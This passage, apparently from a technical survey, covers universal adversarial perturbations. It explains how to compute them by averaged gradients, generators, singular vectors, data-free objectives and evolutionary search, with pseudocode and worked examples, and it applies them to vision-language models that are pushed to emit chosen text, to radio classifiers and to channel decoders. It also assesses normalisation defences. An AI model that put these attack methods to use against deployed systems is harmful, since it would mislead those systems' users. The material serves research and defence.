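When a universal perturbation aimed at the class "sea lion" was added to an image, the classifier's scores for the sum followed its scores for the perturbation alone. Their correlation with the scores for the original image was close to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, left that correlation at 0.91, even though the noise had a vector length at least two and a half times that of the perturbation. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the universal perturbation acts as a feature in its own right, to which "images behave like noise". A short version of the work, *Universal Adversarial Perturbations are Not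 Bugs, They are Features* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), states the claim in its title.

Untargeted universal perturbations dominated the scores less completely. When a perturbation was tailored to one image, by contrast, the scores for the perturbed image stayed correlated with those for the original, even though the network misclassified the perturbed image. Ye and colleagues' finding on dominant labels fits well with the view that universal perturbations dominate the scores. In all nine networks they examined, the most common label among the perturbed images was the one the network gave to the perturbation on its own.

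If images are only a background, the attacker shouldn't need pictures of the classes the network was trained on. Zhang and colleagues tested this with photographs from other datasets. On VGG-16, vectors built from COCO had an average target rate of 75.1% over eight target classes, compared with 75.0% for vectors built from ImageNet. However, white images and random noise worked less well than photographs. The background evidently needs some of the structure of real pictures, so "noise" describes it only loosely.

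The feature is also largely specific to one network. The sea lion vector for VGG-16 changed 37% of ResNet-152's predictions, but only 0.01% of the images were classified as "sea lion". Even on the closely related VGG-19, where the vector changed 83% of predictions, only 14% of the images were classified as "sea lion".

Park and colleagues give a more qualified answer to whether universal perturbations are features. They studied perturbations aimed at a target class, using ten groups of ImageNet classes. When magnified, the universal perturbations contained recognisable parts of the target class, such as the heads of dogs and cats, and the most recognisable patches had the strongest effect on the network. The universal perturbations also kept part of their effect when shifted sideways or up and down. Perturbations tailored to a single image looked meaningless, and their effect fell to chance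 level after a shift of more than eight pixels.

So far this agrees with Zhang and colleagues, and Park and colleagues call the two analyses complementary. But a pattern can dominate a network's output without carrying much information about real objects. To measure that information, Park and colleagues used a test that Andrew Ilyas and colleagues had devised for tailored perturbations. They gave every training image a random new label and added a perturbation aimed at that label, so that only the perturbations linked the images to their labels. They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on normal photographs. Its accuracy was 74.5% with tailored perturbations and 23.2% with universal ones, compared with 10% for guessing. The universal result may be low because many images shared the same perturbation, so the network could learn a few fixed patterns and little else.

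The new network's accuracy fell quickly as the perturbations became more universal, to 34% when each perturbation had to work on 16 images and 19% when it had to work on 256. The recognisable shapes appeared only from about 64 images upwards. Universal perturbations thus look more like their target class to people than tailored ones do, but contain fewer of the subtle patterns from which networks can learn to classify photographs. Tailored perturbations were also better at making networks they were not built for classify images as the target class.

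## Later methods for computing universal perturbations

The 2017 algorithm builds its perturbation one image at a time, but most later methods optimise the perturbation for many images at once. These methods differ in their objective and in what the attacker needs, which may be the network's gradients, a set of images, or only the network's outputs.

### Gradient steps on an averaged loss

The simplest approach treats the perturbation like the weights of a network and trains it by gradient descent. Zhang and colleagues computed their "sea lion" perturbations this way in 2020. For a target class t, one version of their loss for an input x is

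max( highest score of any other class − score of t, −κ ),

with all scores taken at x + v. The loss stops falling once the target class leads by κ, so images that the attack has already won no longer influence the next step. In pseudocode, with step size η and length limit ξ:

```
v ← 0
repeat N times:
    draw a batch of inputs x₁, …, x_m
    g ← average gradient of loss(xᵢ + v, t) with respect to v
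    v ← v − η·g
    if ‖v‖ > ξ:  v ← ξ·v / ‖v‖
return v
```

Zhang and colleagues ran 1,000 rounds with 32 images each and used Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each coordinate.

The reader can follow two steps of plain gradient descent by hand. The inputs (x₁, x₂) are two-dimensional, and classes A, B and C have scores x₁, x₂ and −x₂. The target is A, with η = 0.6, κ = 0.1 and a Euclidean limit of 0.9. The batch consists of (0, 1), which belongs to B, and (0.6, −0.8), which belongs to C. Both inputs have length 1.

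- **Step 1.** The gradient is (−1, 1) for the input in B and (−1, −1) for the input in C. Their second coordinates cancel, so the average is (−1, 0) and v becomes (0.6, 0). The input from C moves to (1.2, −0.8), where A leads by 0.4. The other moves to (0.6, 1) and stays in B.
- **Step 2.** A's lead on the input from C is above κ, so that input contributes nothing. The average gradient is half of (−1, 1), and v becomes (0.9, −0.3). Its length, 0.95, is over the limit, so v shrinks to (0.85, −0.28). The inputs are now at (0.85, 0.72) and (1.45, −1.08), both in A.

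A vector just longer than 0.72, close to (0.6, −0.4), would also have worked. The algorithm doesn't search for it because the loss has no term that favours vectors shorter than the limit.

Zhang and colleagues also tried ignoring the gradient of the rival class's score, so that the attack only raises the target's score. In the example, this version would get stuck at v = (0.9, 0), which leaves the first input in B. In tests on five real networks with a maximum norm of 10 (on the pixel scale from 0 to 255), it had the highest fooling rate on all five but the highest target rate on only two. On VGG-16 it reached a fooling rate of 93.5% and a target rate of 82.8%. On AlexNet its target rate was 49.4%, against 57.6% for the version that also lowers the rival's score.

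In *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021) compute perturbations for untargeted attacks by minimising the cosine similarity between the network's scores for x and for x + v, which requires no labels. The computation takes about a minute on one graphics processor, compared with several hours for the 2017 algorithm. At the same limit of 10, the fooling rate was 97.4% on VGG-16 and 90.2% on ResNet-152.

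VGG-16 classified 90.1% of all perturbed images as "brain coral", the same dominant label that Ye and colleagues found. Two further results are evidence against the idea that dominant labels fill large regions of the image space. When random noise changed 42.7% of VGG-16's predictions, the network classified only 0.1% of images as "brain coral", and the dominant label changed when the researchers trained the vector on images from a different single class.

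The few images that resist these perturbations are largely the same from one vector to the next. Five separately computed vectors each failed on between 1,282 and 1,438 of the 50,000 validation images, and any two shared more than 1,000 failures. If the failures were independent, the overlap would be about 35. The resistant images tend to contain many edges or repeated patterns. Changing the network's predictions on the last 2% or 3% of images may therefore require a longer vector, even when the method finds good directions.

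### Generator networks

Hayes and Danezis (2017), in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, train a second network to produce the perturbation, as the quantum attack QuGAP-A later did. The generator turns 100 random numbers into an image-sized pattern v, and the attacker adds v to a batch of images. If c is the class predicted for the original image, the loss is

log P_c(x + v) − max_{k≠c} log P_k(x + v) + α‖v‖,

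with the first two terms held at zero once the prediction has changed. The last term favours shorter vectors. The attacker scales the pattern to about a tenth of the length limit at first, and raises the scale whenever training stalls.

Hayes and Danezis are unusual in limiting the perturbation's relative size, which they capped at 4% in every experiment. Under the Euclidean limit, VGG-19 misclassified 86.0% of held-out ImageNet images and ResNet-152 misclassified 91.4%. The 2017 algorithm produced error rates of 88.6% and 90.1% in the same test, so the generator had no clear advantage. These are error rates rather than fooling rates, and VGG-19 misclassified 29% of the images without any attack. Targeted attacks were less successful. Under the maximum-norm limit, the target rate for "golf ball" was 51% on VGG-19 and 73% on ResNet-152, and for "stone wall" it was 45% and 59%.

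A generator can produce many different perturbations, because new random numbers give a new perturbation. On CIFAR-10, a generator trained to produce varied perturbations was at most one percentage point less effective than one trained on a single fixed set of numbers. Variety is the main goal of *NAG* (2017), which models the whole distribution of universal perturbations for a network. An attacker who needs only one vector gains little from this. In the 2021 comparison by Zhang and colleagues, *NAG* fooled VGG-16 on 77.6% of images, about 20 percentage points fewer than their direct optimisation method.

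### Singular vectors of a hidden layer

The attacker can also ignore the network's predictions and try to disturb one of its early layers as much as possible. For a small v, the outputs of a layer change by about J(x)v, where J(x) is the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the pixels. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, look for the v that maximises

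Σ ‖J(x)v‖_q^q subject to ‖v‖_p = L,

where the sum runs over a batch of images. If both norms are Euclidean (p = q = 2), the solution is the leading singular vector of the matrix A obtained by stacking all the J(x). The power method finds it by multiplying v by A, then by the transpose of A, rescaling the result and repeating. For other norms, the method also applies a simple function to every entry after each multiplication. With 64 images and the first pooling layer of VGG-19, A would take up about 30 terabytes, but automatic differentiation computes the products without storing it.

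The experiments used p = ∞ and q = 10. With p = ∞, the function applied after the second multiplication keeps only the sign of each entry. Every pixel value therefore changes by the full limit of 10, which gives r = 7.8%, the largest relative size this limit allows.

With only 64 images, the best vectors fooled VGG-19 on 60% of the validation set, VGG-16 on 52% and ResNet-50 on 44%. With 16 images, the rate on VGG-19 was still 56%, whereas the 2017 algorithm needed about 3,000 images for comparable rates. These rates are far below those of the averaged gradient methods, probably because a large disturbance in a hidden layer doesn't have to change the prediction. In VGG-19, the layer that gave the best vector had a singular value of 785, while another with a value of 3,064 gave a fooling rate of only 52%. The objective also has the same value for v and −v, although they can have different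 effects on the predictions. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) adds a limit on the number of nonzero entries in v.

### Attacks without training images

Data-free methods use the network but no real photographs. In 2017, Konda Reddy Mopuri and colleagues introduced Fast Feature Fool, which feeds the perturbation alone into the network and maximises the activations in every layer.

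Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *TRM-UAP*, refine this objective by using the layer outputs before ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. Let C₊ and C₋ be the positive and negative outputs of a convolutional layer. The attack maximises

Σ log‖C₊‖ − α Σ log‖C₋‖

under a maximum-norm limit. Suppose a layer's outputs are 3, −0.1 and −2, of which only the 3 passes through ReLU. Reducing the negative part can lift −0.1 just above zero, and later steps can then increase it along with the 3. Both sums leave out the deepest layers, because early layers detect similar patterns in different networks and a vector that disturbs them should transfer better. Each update is a gradient step followed by clipping. Liu and colleagues add the vector to artificial images made of noise or jigsaw-like patches, which become more complex as training goes on. Their average fooling rate on ImageNet networks was higher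 than that of the earlier data-free methods they tested.

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues found that methods that used no images had lower fooling rates than their own gradient method, which used photographs from COCO instead of the network's training images. On VGG-16, with a maximum norm of 10, Fast Feature Fool had a fooling rate of 47.1%, an improved version had 63.1%, and the gradient method had 92.2%.

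The method in the 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues does not even need access to the network. It uses stripes and checkerboards as perturbations, and these were enough for a strong attack without any optimisation.

### Evolutionary search

An attacker who can query a network but can't compute its gradients can breed perturbations instead. Wang, Khosravy and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks*, keep a population of 50 patterns and score each by

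fitness = misclassification rate − λ · max(0, ‖v‖ − ε).

Patterns with higher scores are more likely to become parents. A child takes each pixel value at random from one of its two parents, and a small share of the values then changes at random. The length allowance ε shrinks from 85 to 35 over 64 generations. The algorithm changes its batch of 64 images every four generations so that the patterns don't specialise.

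The vector's Euclidean norm fell from about 110 to about 40, apparently in standardised coordinates, where one unit is about 58 steps on the 0–255 scale. A norm of 40 is then a raw length of about 2,300, or r = 4.6%, which is consistent with the paper's figure of less than 50 for the mean squared pixel change. If the coordinates ran from 0 to 1, the mean squared change would be nearly 700.

The final vector lowered GoogLeNet's accuracy from 69.8% to 40.6%. Although the search used only GoogLeNet, the vector also lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 30.9% and that of the vision transformer ViT-B/16 from 81.1% to 58.2%. An evolutionary attack from 2024 had lowered GoogLeNet's accuracy to 44.6% with a mean squared change of 394, which corresponds to a perturbation about 15% as long as an average image.

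The search seems to have shortened the vector more than it raised the error rate. In the paper's illustration, a pattern from the first generation already led to 33 errors on 64 images, and one from the last generation led to 35.

### Comparison by relative size

The following results can be put on a common scale for 224-by-224 photographs, with an average raw length of 50,000:

| Method | Network | Relative size | Result |
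|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged gradient with a target (Zhang and colleagues, 2020) | VGG-16 | up to 7.8% | 93.5% fooled, 82.8% in the target class |
| Cosine similarity (Zhang and colleagues, 2021) | VGG-16 | up to 7.8% | 97.4% fooled |
| Generator (Hayes and Danezis) | VGG-19 | up to 4% | 86.0% misclassified |
| Singular vector (Khrulkov and Oseledets) | VGG-19 | 7.8% | 60% fooled |
| Evolutionary search (Wang and colleagues) | GoogLeNet | about 4.6% | 59.4% misclassified |

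Gradients of the network's output make universal perturbations much more effective. At r = 4%, the 2017 algorithm, which uses them, changed 82% of GoogLeNet's predictions, while evolutionary search with a slightly longer perturbation raised the error rate by only 29 percentage points.

The two gradient methods are harder to rank by length because a maximum-norm limit doesn't fix the Euclidean length. The 2020 pseudocode rescales the whole vector so that its largest entry equals the limit, which can leave most entries well below it. The 2021 method clips each entry separately, so many entries can equal the limit. Two vectors with the same limit of 10 can therefore differ considerably in r.

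### Perturbations that must survive changes or obey rules

A sticker on a camera lens adds the same pattern to every picture, but the pattern may be slightly rotated, stretched or faded. In *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Xu and Singh (2022) average the loss over both images and random transformations τ, so the network's input is x + τ(v). They take projected gradient steps until v works under enough of the transformations. They check this on a sample of 738 transformations, which is enough to estimate how often v works with a margin of error of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence. Their vectors were up to 23% more robust than those from baseline methods.

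The ImageNet experiments limited the perturbation's Euclidean norm to 100 in the network's normalised coordinates. With the usual standard deviations, this is about 5,800 on the raw pixel scale, nearly three times the 2017 limit.

Other data are subject to rules that adding a fixed vector can easily break. For example, a loan application might list debt, income and the ratio of the two. Lowering the debt by 10 changes the ratio from 0.40 to 0.20 for an applicant with a debt of 20 and an income of 50, but from 0.50 to 0.33 for one with a debt of 30 and an income of 60. No single vector can make this change and give both applicants the right ratio. Looser rules, such as an upper limit on the ratio, allow the attacker more perturbations.

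Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, write such rules as g(x) ≤ b and solve

minimise ½‖v‖² subject to g(x + v) ≤ b and a wrong prediction, for every training input x.

The algorithm turns each condition into a penalty with an adjustable weight. It alternates between changing v to lower the total and raising the weights of conditions that v still violates. An attack counts as a success only if the perturbed input fools the classifier and obeys the rules. On data from lending, network traffic, medicine and industrial systems, the success rate was between 2.9 and 47.9 percentage points above that of the strongest competing method. The training inputs all come from one class, so v only has to move inputs across the boundary in one direction. The optimisation determines the length of v, with no fixed limit, so these rates can't be compared with the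 image results at a common r.

### Models that read images and text

A universal perturbation need not send every input to the same class, even when the classifier is linear. Suppose the scores for four classes are (5, 0, 2, 1) for pictures of cats and (0, 5, 1, 2) for pictures of dogs. A vector that raises the last two scores by 10 changes these to (5, 0, 12, 11) and (0, 5, 11, 12). The classifier then assigns cats to the third class and dogs to the fourth. The vector narrows the choice to two classes, and the original picture determines which of them scores higher.

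The attacker can't reverse this assignment on a linear classifier. The classifier scores the third class one point above the fourth for cats and one point below it for dogs. Adding a fixed vector changes this difference by the same amount for both, so any vector that puts the fourth class ahead for cats also puts it further ahead for dogs. Sending inputs to freely chosen targets requires a nonlinear network.

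Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Router*, do this with vision-language models, which take an image and a question and reply in text. Their perturbation fills a frame six pixels wide around the image, or four small patches in its corners. They choose a target text for each class of image, and their loss rewards the model for giving that text and penalises any probability it assigns to the other classes' texts. They optimise the perturbation in standardised coordinates. When they used raw pixel values instead, success on Qwen2.5-VL with five targets fell from 66% to zero.

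An attack succeeds only if the model's output matches the target text exactly, which is much stricter than changing a prediction. These are the success rates on new ImageNet pictures with the frame and one-word targets:

| Model | Two targets | Five targets |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 95% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 93% | 66% |
| InternVL3 | 98% | 80% |

With nine targets, the rate on Qwen2.5-VL fell to 31%. Each target had only 20 test pictures, so these figures are rough. On frames from driving videos, where the classes look much more alike, the average success rate with five targets was 62%.

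The perturbations also worked on the newer models when the user asked a question that was not used in training. Li and colleagues trained them with 50 prompts and tested them with ten others. The success rate was 84% on both Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, but 14% on the older LLaVA-1.5.

Their explanation resembles the linear example. If φ(x) stands for the model's internal features of an image, then

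φ(x + v) ≈ φ(v) + J·x,

where J is the matrix of derivatives at v. The term φ(v) moves all images to a distant region of the feature space, and J·x separates them again according to their content. This treats the picture as a small correction to the perturbation, much as Zhang and colleagues described images as noise. As an approximation it is crude. At the largest image magnitudes tested, the relative error was between 76% and 91% on the three models, and Li and colleagues present the formula only as a qualitative guide.

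The attack limits the area of the perturbation, not its length, so the paper gives no relative size. The frame is plainly visible and has 7,056 pixels, which is 7.8% of a 300-by-300 image. If the attack changes these pixels by about as much as their typical value, the relative size r is roughly √0.078, or 0.28. The same estimate gives 0.13 for the corner patches, which cover 1,600 pixels. Both values are far above the 0.04 used for invisible perturbations.

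All three models are open-weight, have seven or eight billion parameters and date from 2023 to 2025. The attack requires full access to their weights, and Li and colleagues did not test larger or closed models.

### Radio signals and channel decoders

Radio engineers state the strength of a perturbation as a power ratio in decibels. Power is proportional to squared length, so

r = 10^(dB/20).

A ratio of −10 dB corresponds to a relative size of 0.32, and −20 dB to 0.1. The 4% used for photographs is −28 dB.

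Radio papers often compare the perturbation with the background noise instead of the signal. Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2025), in *A Neural Rejection System Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Radio Signal Classification*, convert this into a length limit with

r = √( PNR / (SNR + 1) ),

where PNR is the ratio of perturbation power to noise power and SNR that of signal power to noise power, both as plain numbers. The 1 is there because the received signal includes the noise. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB, a perturbation as powerful as the noise (0 dB) has r = 0.30. At −10 dB relative to the noise, r is 0.095. A perturbation that would ruin a photograph can thus be no stronger than the noise that a radio receiver already has to cope with.

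One later attack adapts the 2017 algorithm to a network that recognises eleven types of radio modulation, and needs only 50 signals. At r = 0.30, the network was nearly 20 percentage points less accurate than a version that could reject suspicious inputs.

In *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations*, Lei, Jalali and colleagues (2026) attack neural decoders, which recover a coded message from a noisy signal. One of their universal attacks takes gradient steps on an averaged loss. Another uses the leading eigenvector of the average of qqᵀ, where q is the gradient of the loss at a given signal. The derivation of the eigenvector attack covers only universal directions, not fixed vectors.

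The paper limits the perturbation to 0.001 times the length of the received signal, but also describes this as one thousandth of the signal's energy, which would make r = 0.032. The channel noise makes it possible to check both readings. If the noise is normal with standard deviation σ in each coordinate and a decoder fails with probability p, then by the Neyman–Pearson lemma a fixed vector of length ℓ can raise the failure rate to at most

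Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) + ℓ/σ ).

For the decoder CrossMPT with a 49-bit code at 4 dB, the gradient attack raised the share of messages with at least one wrong bit from 1.1% to 2.5%. Random noise of the same length raised it only to 1.3%. The formula allows up to 3.1% if r is 0.032 but less than 1.2% if r is 0.001, so only the energy reading fits the measured 2.5%.

Neither reading fits the results at 6 dB. The reported failure rate rises from 0.002% to 0.16%, but a fixed vector with r = 0.032 could raise it to at most 0.015% with any decoder. Either the perturbation was longer than stated, or it was not simply added to the received signal. The 4 dB results are therefore safer evidence.

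Universal vectors computed for a neural decoder had much less effect on conventional decoders. With a 121-bit code at 4 dB, one such vector raised the failure rate of the neural decoder ECCT from 12% to 20%, but raised that of the conventional min-sum decoder only from 18.5% to 18.9%.

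## Normalisation as a defence

Adding a fixed vector to an input changes the input's length and average level. Normalisation adjusts both, so a defender might hope that it also undoes the attack. If the system normalises the whole input, a short calculation shows how much of the vector remains. Normalisation inside a network is harder to analyse, and most published experiments on it used perturbations tailored to single images.

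### Rescaling and length checks

Dividing x + v by its length scales x and v by the same factor, so the relative size r stays the same. Rescaling therefore can't change the prediction of a classifier that uses only an input's direction, such as the earlier linear classifier in 784 dimensions.

Rescaling stops attacks that work by lengthening the input, such as the one on data spread through a ball. It also makes long vectors less effective against some classifiers. Suppose a classifier assigns x to the target class when w·x is above c, where w has length 1 and c is between 0 and 1. If a unit-length input is perpendicular to w, a vector added along w must be longer than c to move the input into the target class without rescaling, and longer than c/√(1 − c²) with it. Rescaling therefore raises the required length from 0.95 to 3.04 when c = 0.95, but only from 0.1 to 0.1005 when c = 0.1.

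If all genuine inputs have length 1, the system could instead reject inputs of any other length. Adding a perpendicular perturbation of length r increases the input's length to √(1 + r²). At r = 1 this is 1.41, which is easy to spot, but at r = 0.04 it is only 1.0008. The universal perturbations in *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) were roughly 4% of the average image norm. Raw photographs differ in length by far more than 0.08%, so a length check that accepts them would also accept the perturbed versions.

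Even a strict length check can miss the inputs that the attack fools. In the linear example, a vector of length r changes the class of an input only if the cosine t between the two is between −r and 0. The new length, √(1 + 2rt + r²), is then between √(1 − r²) and √(1 + r²). At r = 0.1 the target rate is 99.7%, and every fooled input is within about 0.5% of length 1. A check with a tolerance of 1% would reject about 8% of the inputs, all of which were already in the target class before the attack.

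An attacker who can edit the data directly can get past the check more easily by rescaling x + v to length 1 before submitting it. Rescaling keeps the direction the same, and the result passes the check however large r is. Length checks are therefore most useful against attackers who can only add to the signal, for example with a radio transmitter.

### Subtracting a mean

Subtracting the mean of the current batch from every input can remove a universal perturbation v, while subtracting a stored average leaves v unchanged. If a fraction q of the inputs in a batch carry v, the batch mean rises by qv, so subtracting it leaves (1 − q)v in the attacked inputs and adds −qv to the clean ones.

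| Share attacked | Left on attacked inputs | Added to clean inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99v | −0.01v |
| 50% | 0.5v | −0.5v |
| 90% | 0.1v | −0.9v |
| 100% | nothing | (no clean inputs) |

If every input carries the vector v, subtracting the batch mean removes it exactly, whatever its length. A sticker on a camera lens comes close to this. Someone who uploads a few altered pictures to a busy service is in the first row and loses almost none of the perturbation's effect. When half the batch is attacked, doubling the length of v restores its full effect. At 90%, the defence protects the attacked inputs but adds nearly all of v, with its sign reversed, to the few clean ones.

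The batch must also be large and varied. Subtracting the mean from a batch of one input leaves zero, and subtracting it from a batch of a single class removes most of what identifies that class. Even in a varied batch, the mean of n inputs differs from the true mean by about 1/√n of the length of a centred input. For 128 ImageNet photographs, that error has a length of about 2,000, the same as the universal vectors of 2017, but it is much less harmful because nobody chose its direction to fool the classifier.

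Normalising with a running average does not require large batches. If each update moves the stored mean a tenth of the way towards the current mean, and an attacker starts adding the same vector to every input, normalisation removes the vector gradually. About 10% of it is left after 22 updates, so the attack works at first and then weakens unless the attacker changes the vector.

Subtracting each image's own mean removes only the uniform-brightness part of v. If v changes every pixel value by 10, upwards for 55% of the values and downwards for the rest, its average is 1, and subtracting that leaves 99.5% of its length. The image loses much more of its length, so the relative size of v rises. Subtracting ImageNet's average colour raised r from 0.04 to about 0.09, and subtracting each image's own average colour shortens the images at least as much.

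Many systems then divide by the image's own standard deviation, which amplifies the perturbation in low-contrast images. A perturbation with a Euclidean length of 2,000 amounts to about 5 steps per pixel value on the 0–255 scale. That is 9% of the standard deviation of a typical photograph (about 58), but 26% of that of a foggy one (20).

### Attackers who know the defence

Let N be the normalisation step and f the classifier behind it. The defended system f(N(x)) is itself a classifier, and an informed attacker optimises the perturbation v for the whole system. By the chain rule, the attacker's gradient is the gradient of f multiplied by the transposed matrix of N's derivatives. When N rescales inputs to a fixed length, this multiplication removes the part of each step that would only lengthen the input, so the attacker no longer wastes any of the limit on v's length on it.

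If an attack computed for f alone succeeds against f(N(x)), the defence is weak, but if it fails, an attack that accounts for N may still succeed. Local Gradients Smoothing, a defence against adversarial patches by Muzammal Naseer and colleagues, gave little protection against an attack that accounted for it. The defence dims the parts of a picture where pixel values change abruptly. In *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021) included this step when they optimised a patch against the image network ResNet-50. Accuracy under attack was 1.0%, compared with 0.3% for the undefended network.

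Some defences include steps without useful derivatives. An attacker can run the real step when computing the prediction and ignore it when computing the gradient, a method Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published in 2018. Attacks that use no gradients can also show whether a defence has only made the gradient misleading.

Tests of this kind are almost entirely missing for added vectors, even in work from 2025 and 2026. No published experiment seems to have optimised a single added vector through a normalisation defence and reported how long the vector had to be. The results on batch normalisation and unit-length features come from random noise or perturbations tailored to individual inputs, so they are only indirect evidence about universal perturbations.

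### Batch normalisation with stored statistics

Batch normalisation standardises the features inside a network. For each feature h, it computes

γ · (h − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β,

where μ and σ² are the feature's mean and variance, ε is a small constant, and the network learns γ and β. During training, μ and σ² come from the current batch. The network also keeps running averages of them, and it normally uses these stored values once training is over.

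With stored statistics, batch normalisation is a fixed linear function plus a constant. If the attack adds a to its input h, the output changes by γa/√(σ² + ε), whatever the network's input. One could merge batch normalisation into the weights of the layer before it without changing the network's predictions. Stored statistics therefore can't filter out a universal perturbation. Any effect on robustness must come from the weights that training finds when the layer is present.

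The universal attacks of 2017 are consistent with this. ResNet-152 uses batch normalisation and the original VGG-16 does not, yet vectors of the same length fooled both on about 90% of images. The two networks differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether batch normalisation helps or harms.

Controlled comparisons suggest that batch normalisation makes networks less robust, at least against perturbations tailored to individual images. In *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019) trained the same networks with and without it, then attacked them with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps within a length limit. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, batch normalisation raised accuracy on clean images from 92.6% to 94.5% but lowered accuracy under an attack of limited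 Euclidean length from 22.0% to 1.6%. For VGG-16 on ImageNet, it reduced the share of attacked images with the right class among the top five predictions from 32.8% to 22.0%. Galloway and colleagues say that their tests are not a formal security evaluation. A stronger attack could narrow the gap by finding more weaknesses in the networks without batch normalisation.

Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020), in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, found the same pattern for three related methods. Layer normalisation takes its mean and variance from all the features of one input, instance normalisation from one channel of one input, and group normalisation from a group of channels. These are their results for ResNet-50 under a PGD attack of Euclidean length 0.25:

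| Normalisation | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2% | 29.2% | 71.6% | 28.0% |
| Batch | 95.6% | 9.2% | 76.5% | 19.5% |
| Instance | 93.4% | 10.8% | 68.0% | 13.7% |
| Layer | 90.4% | 7.2% | 71.1% | 17.4% |
| Group | 92.6% | 6.4% | 74.7% | 20.3% |

If pixels ran from 0 to 1, that length is an r of about 0.9% on CIFAR-10 and 0.13% on ImageNet.

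Benz and colleagues argue that normalisation helps networks learn "non-robust" features, patterns that predict the class well but that a small perturbation can reverse. If so, normalisation may have less effect on universal attacks, because Park and colleagues found that universal perturbations contain fewer of these patterns than tailored ones.

Division by σ offers a more direct explanation. If a feature has a standard deviation of 0.01 in genuine data, an attack that adds 0.03 to it shifts the normalised value by three standard deviations. Training may counteract this by producing a small γ, but this isn't guaranteed. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues, 2026) proves that when the statistics come from the current batch, the largest possible ratio of output change to input change can grow exponentially with the number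 of layers, even if every weight matrix preserves length.

The proof compares two almost identical batches, one whose inputs leave some direction unused and one whose inputs vary very slightly along it. Repeated normalisation enlarges this variation until it is as large as the variation in other directions. The weights are specially chosen, so the theorem describes a worst case rather than typical networks. In experiments on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, random noise that introduced new directions into an image lowered accuracy much more than equally strong noise along directions already present in it.

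### Batch normalisation with current statistics

A network can also keep normalising with the current batch's statistics after training. In a fully connected first layer, a universal vector shifts a given feature by the same amount for every input. If every input in the batch contains the vector, subtracting the batch mean removes this shift exactly, so the attack has no effect.

In a convolutional network, mean subtraction in the first layer leaves most of the vector v intact. The mean is taken over all positions in the picture as well as all inputs, whereas the filter's response to v varies with position. If the response is +3 on the left half of the picture and −3 on the right, its average is zero and subtraction removes nothing. Apart from edge effects, the average response depends only on the average of v in each colour channel, so the first layer removes only the uniform-colour part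 of v. Later layers may remove more, because the ReLUs in between can turn a varying pattern into a general rise in some channel.

Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020), in *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach*, compared stored and current statistics in the same trained networks, using batches of 128 images. The table gives accuracy under PGD attacks with a maximum-norm limit.

| Dataset | Limit (pixels from 0 to 1) | Stored statistics | Current statistics |
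|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 7.7% | 69.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 23.1% | 46.6% |
| ImageNet | 0.008 | 4.4% | 19.0% |

Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 92.1% to 87.2%. Awais and colleagues attribute the vulnerability to the stored statistics, which no longer match the features once an attack shifts them. They found that the attacks tended to shift the same channels in the same direction from batch to batch. Perturbations tailored to individual inputs therefore seem to share a component, and a universal perturbation should cause these shifts even more consistently.

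There are two reasons to discount these gains. Every image in the attacked batches was perturbed, which is when batch statistics help most; if only one image in 128 were perturbed, the statistics would hardly change. The paper also doesn't specify whether the attack computed its gradients using the current batch statistics. If it used the stored statistics, the perturbations were designed for a slightly different network from the one they were tested on.

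The explanation is also doubtful. If it were right, layer normalisation should be more robust than batch normalisation, because it has no stored statistics. Awais and colleagues found this on CIFAR-10 with a 20-layer ResNet (30.1% against 23.8%), but Benz and colleagues found the opposite with a 50-layer ResNet.

Small batches are another problem, because accuracy collapses when the system has too few inputs from which to estimate the statistics. Awais and colleagues therefore designed RobustNorm, which subtracts the mean and divides by a power of the feature's range:

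(h − μ) / (max − min)^p, with p = 0.2.

This raised accuracy under attack from 22% to 70% on CIFAR-10 and from 4.4% to 20.5% on ImageNet. A version with a stored mean also works on small batches and did almost as well on ImageNet, at 18.7%. On CIFAR-10 with a 38-layer ResNet, accuracy was 72% under PGD but only 29% under the Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attack, which searches for a small perturbation that succeeds instead of working within a fixed limit. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but such a large difference suggests that PGD missed many perturbations that work.

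Normalising with statistics from the current batch also lets one input affect the predictions for others. This matters in test-time adaptation, in which a model adjusts to new conditions such as fog while in use. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) describes an early group of methods that replace the stored statistics with those of the current batch. According to *Adapt in the Wild* (2025), shared statistics work poorly when a batch mixes images from several conditions.

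An attacker can exploit this dependence by placing altered images in the batch. Adding a vector u to a share q of the inputs shifts all the others by −qu, so an attacker who controls a tenth of the batch needs a u ten times as long as the shift they want. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) showed that images altered by at most 8/255 per pixel can noticeably change the statistics of the last few layers. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) optimises such images so that their effect on the batch mean and variance pushes other images in the batch towards a target class.

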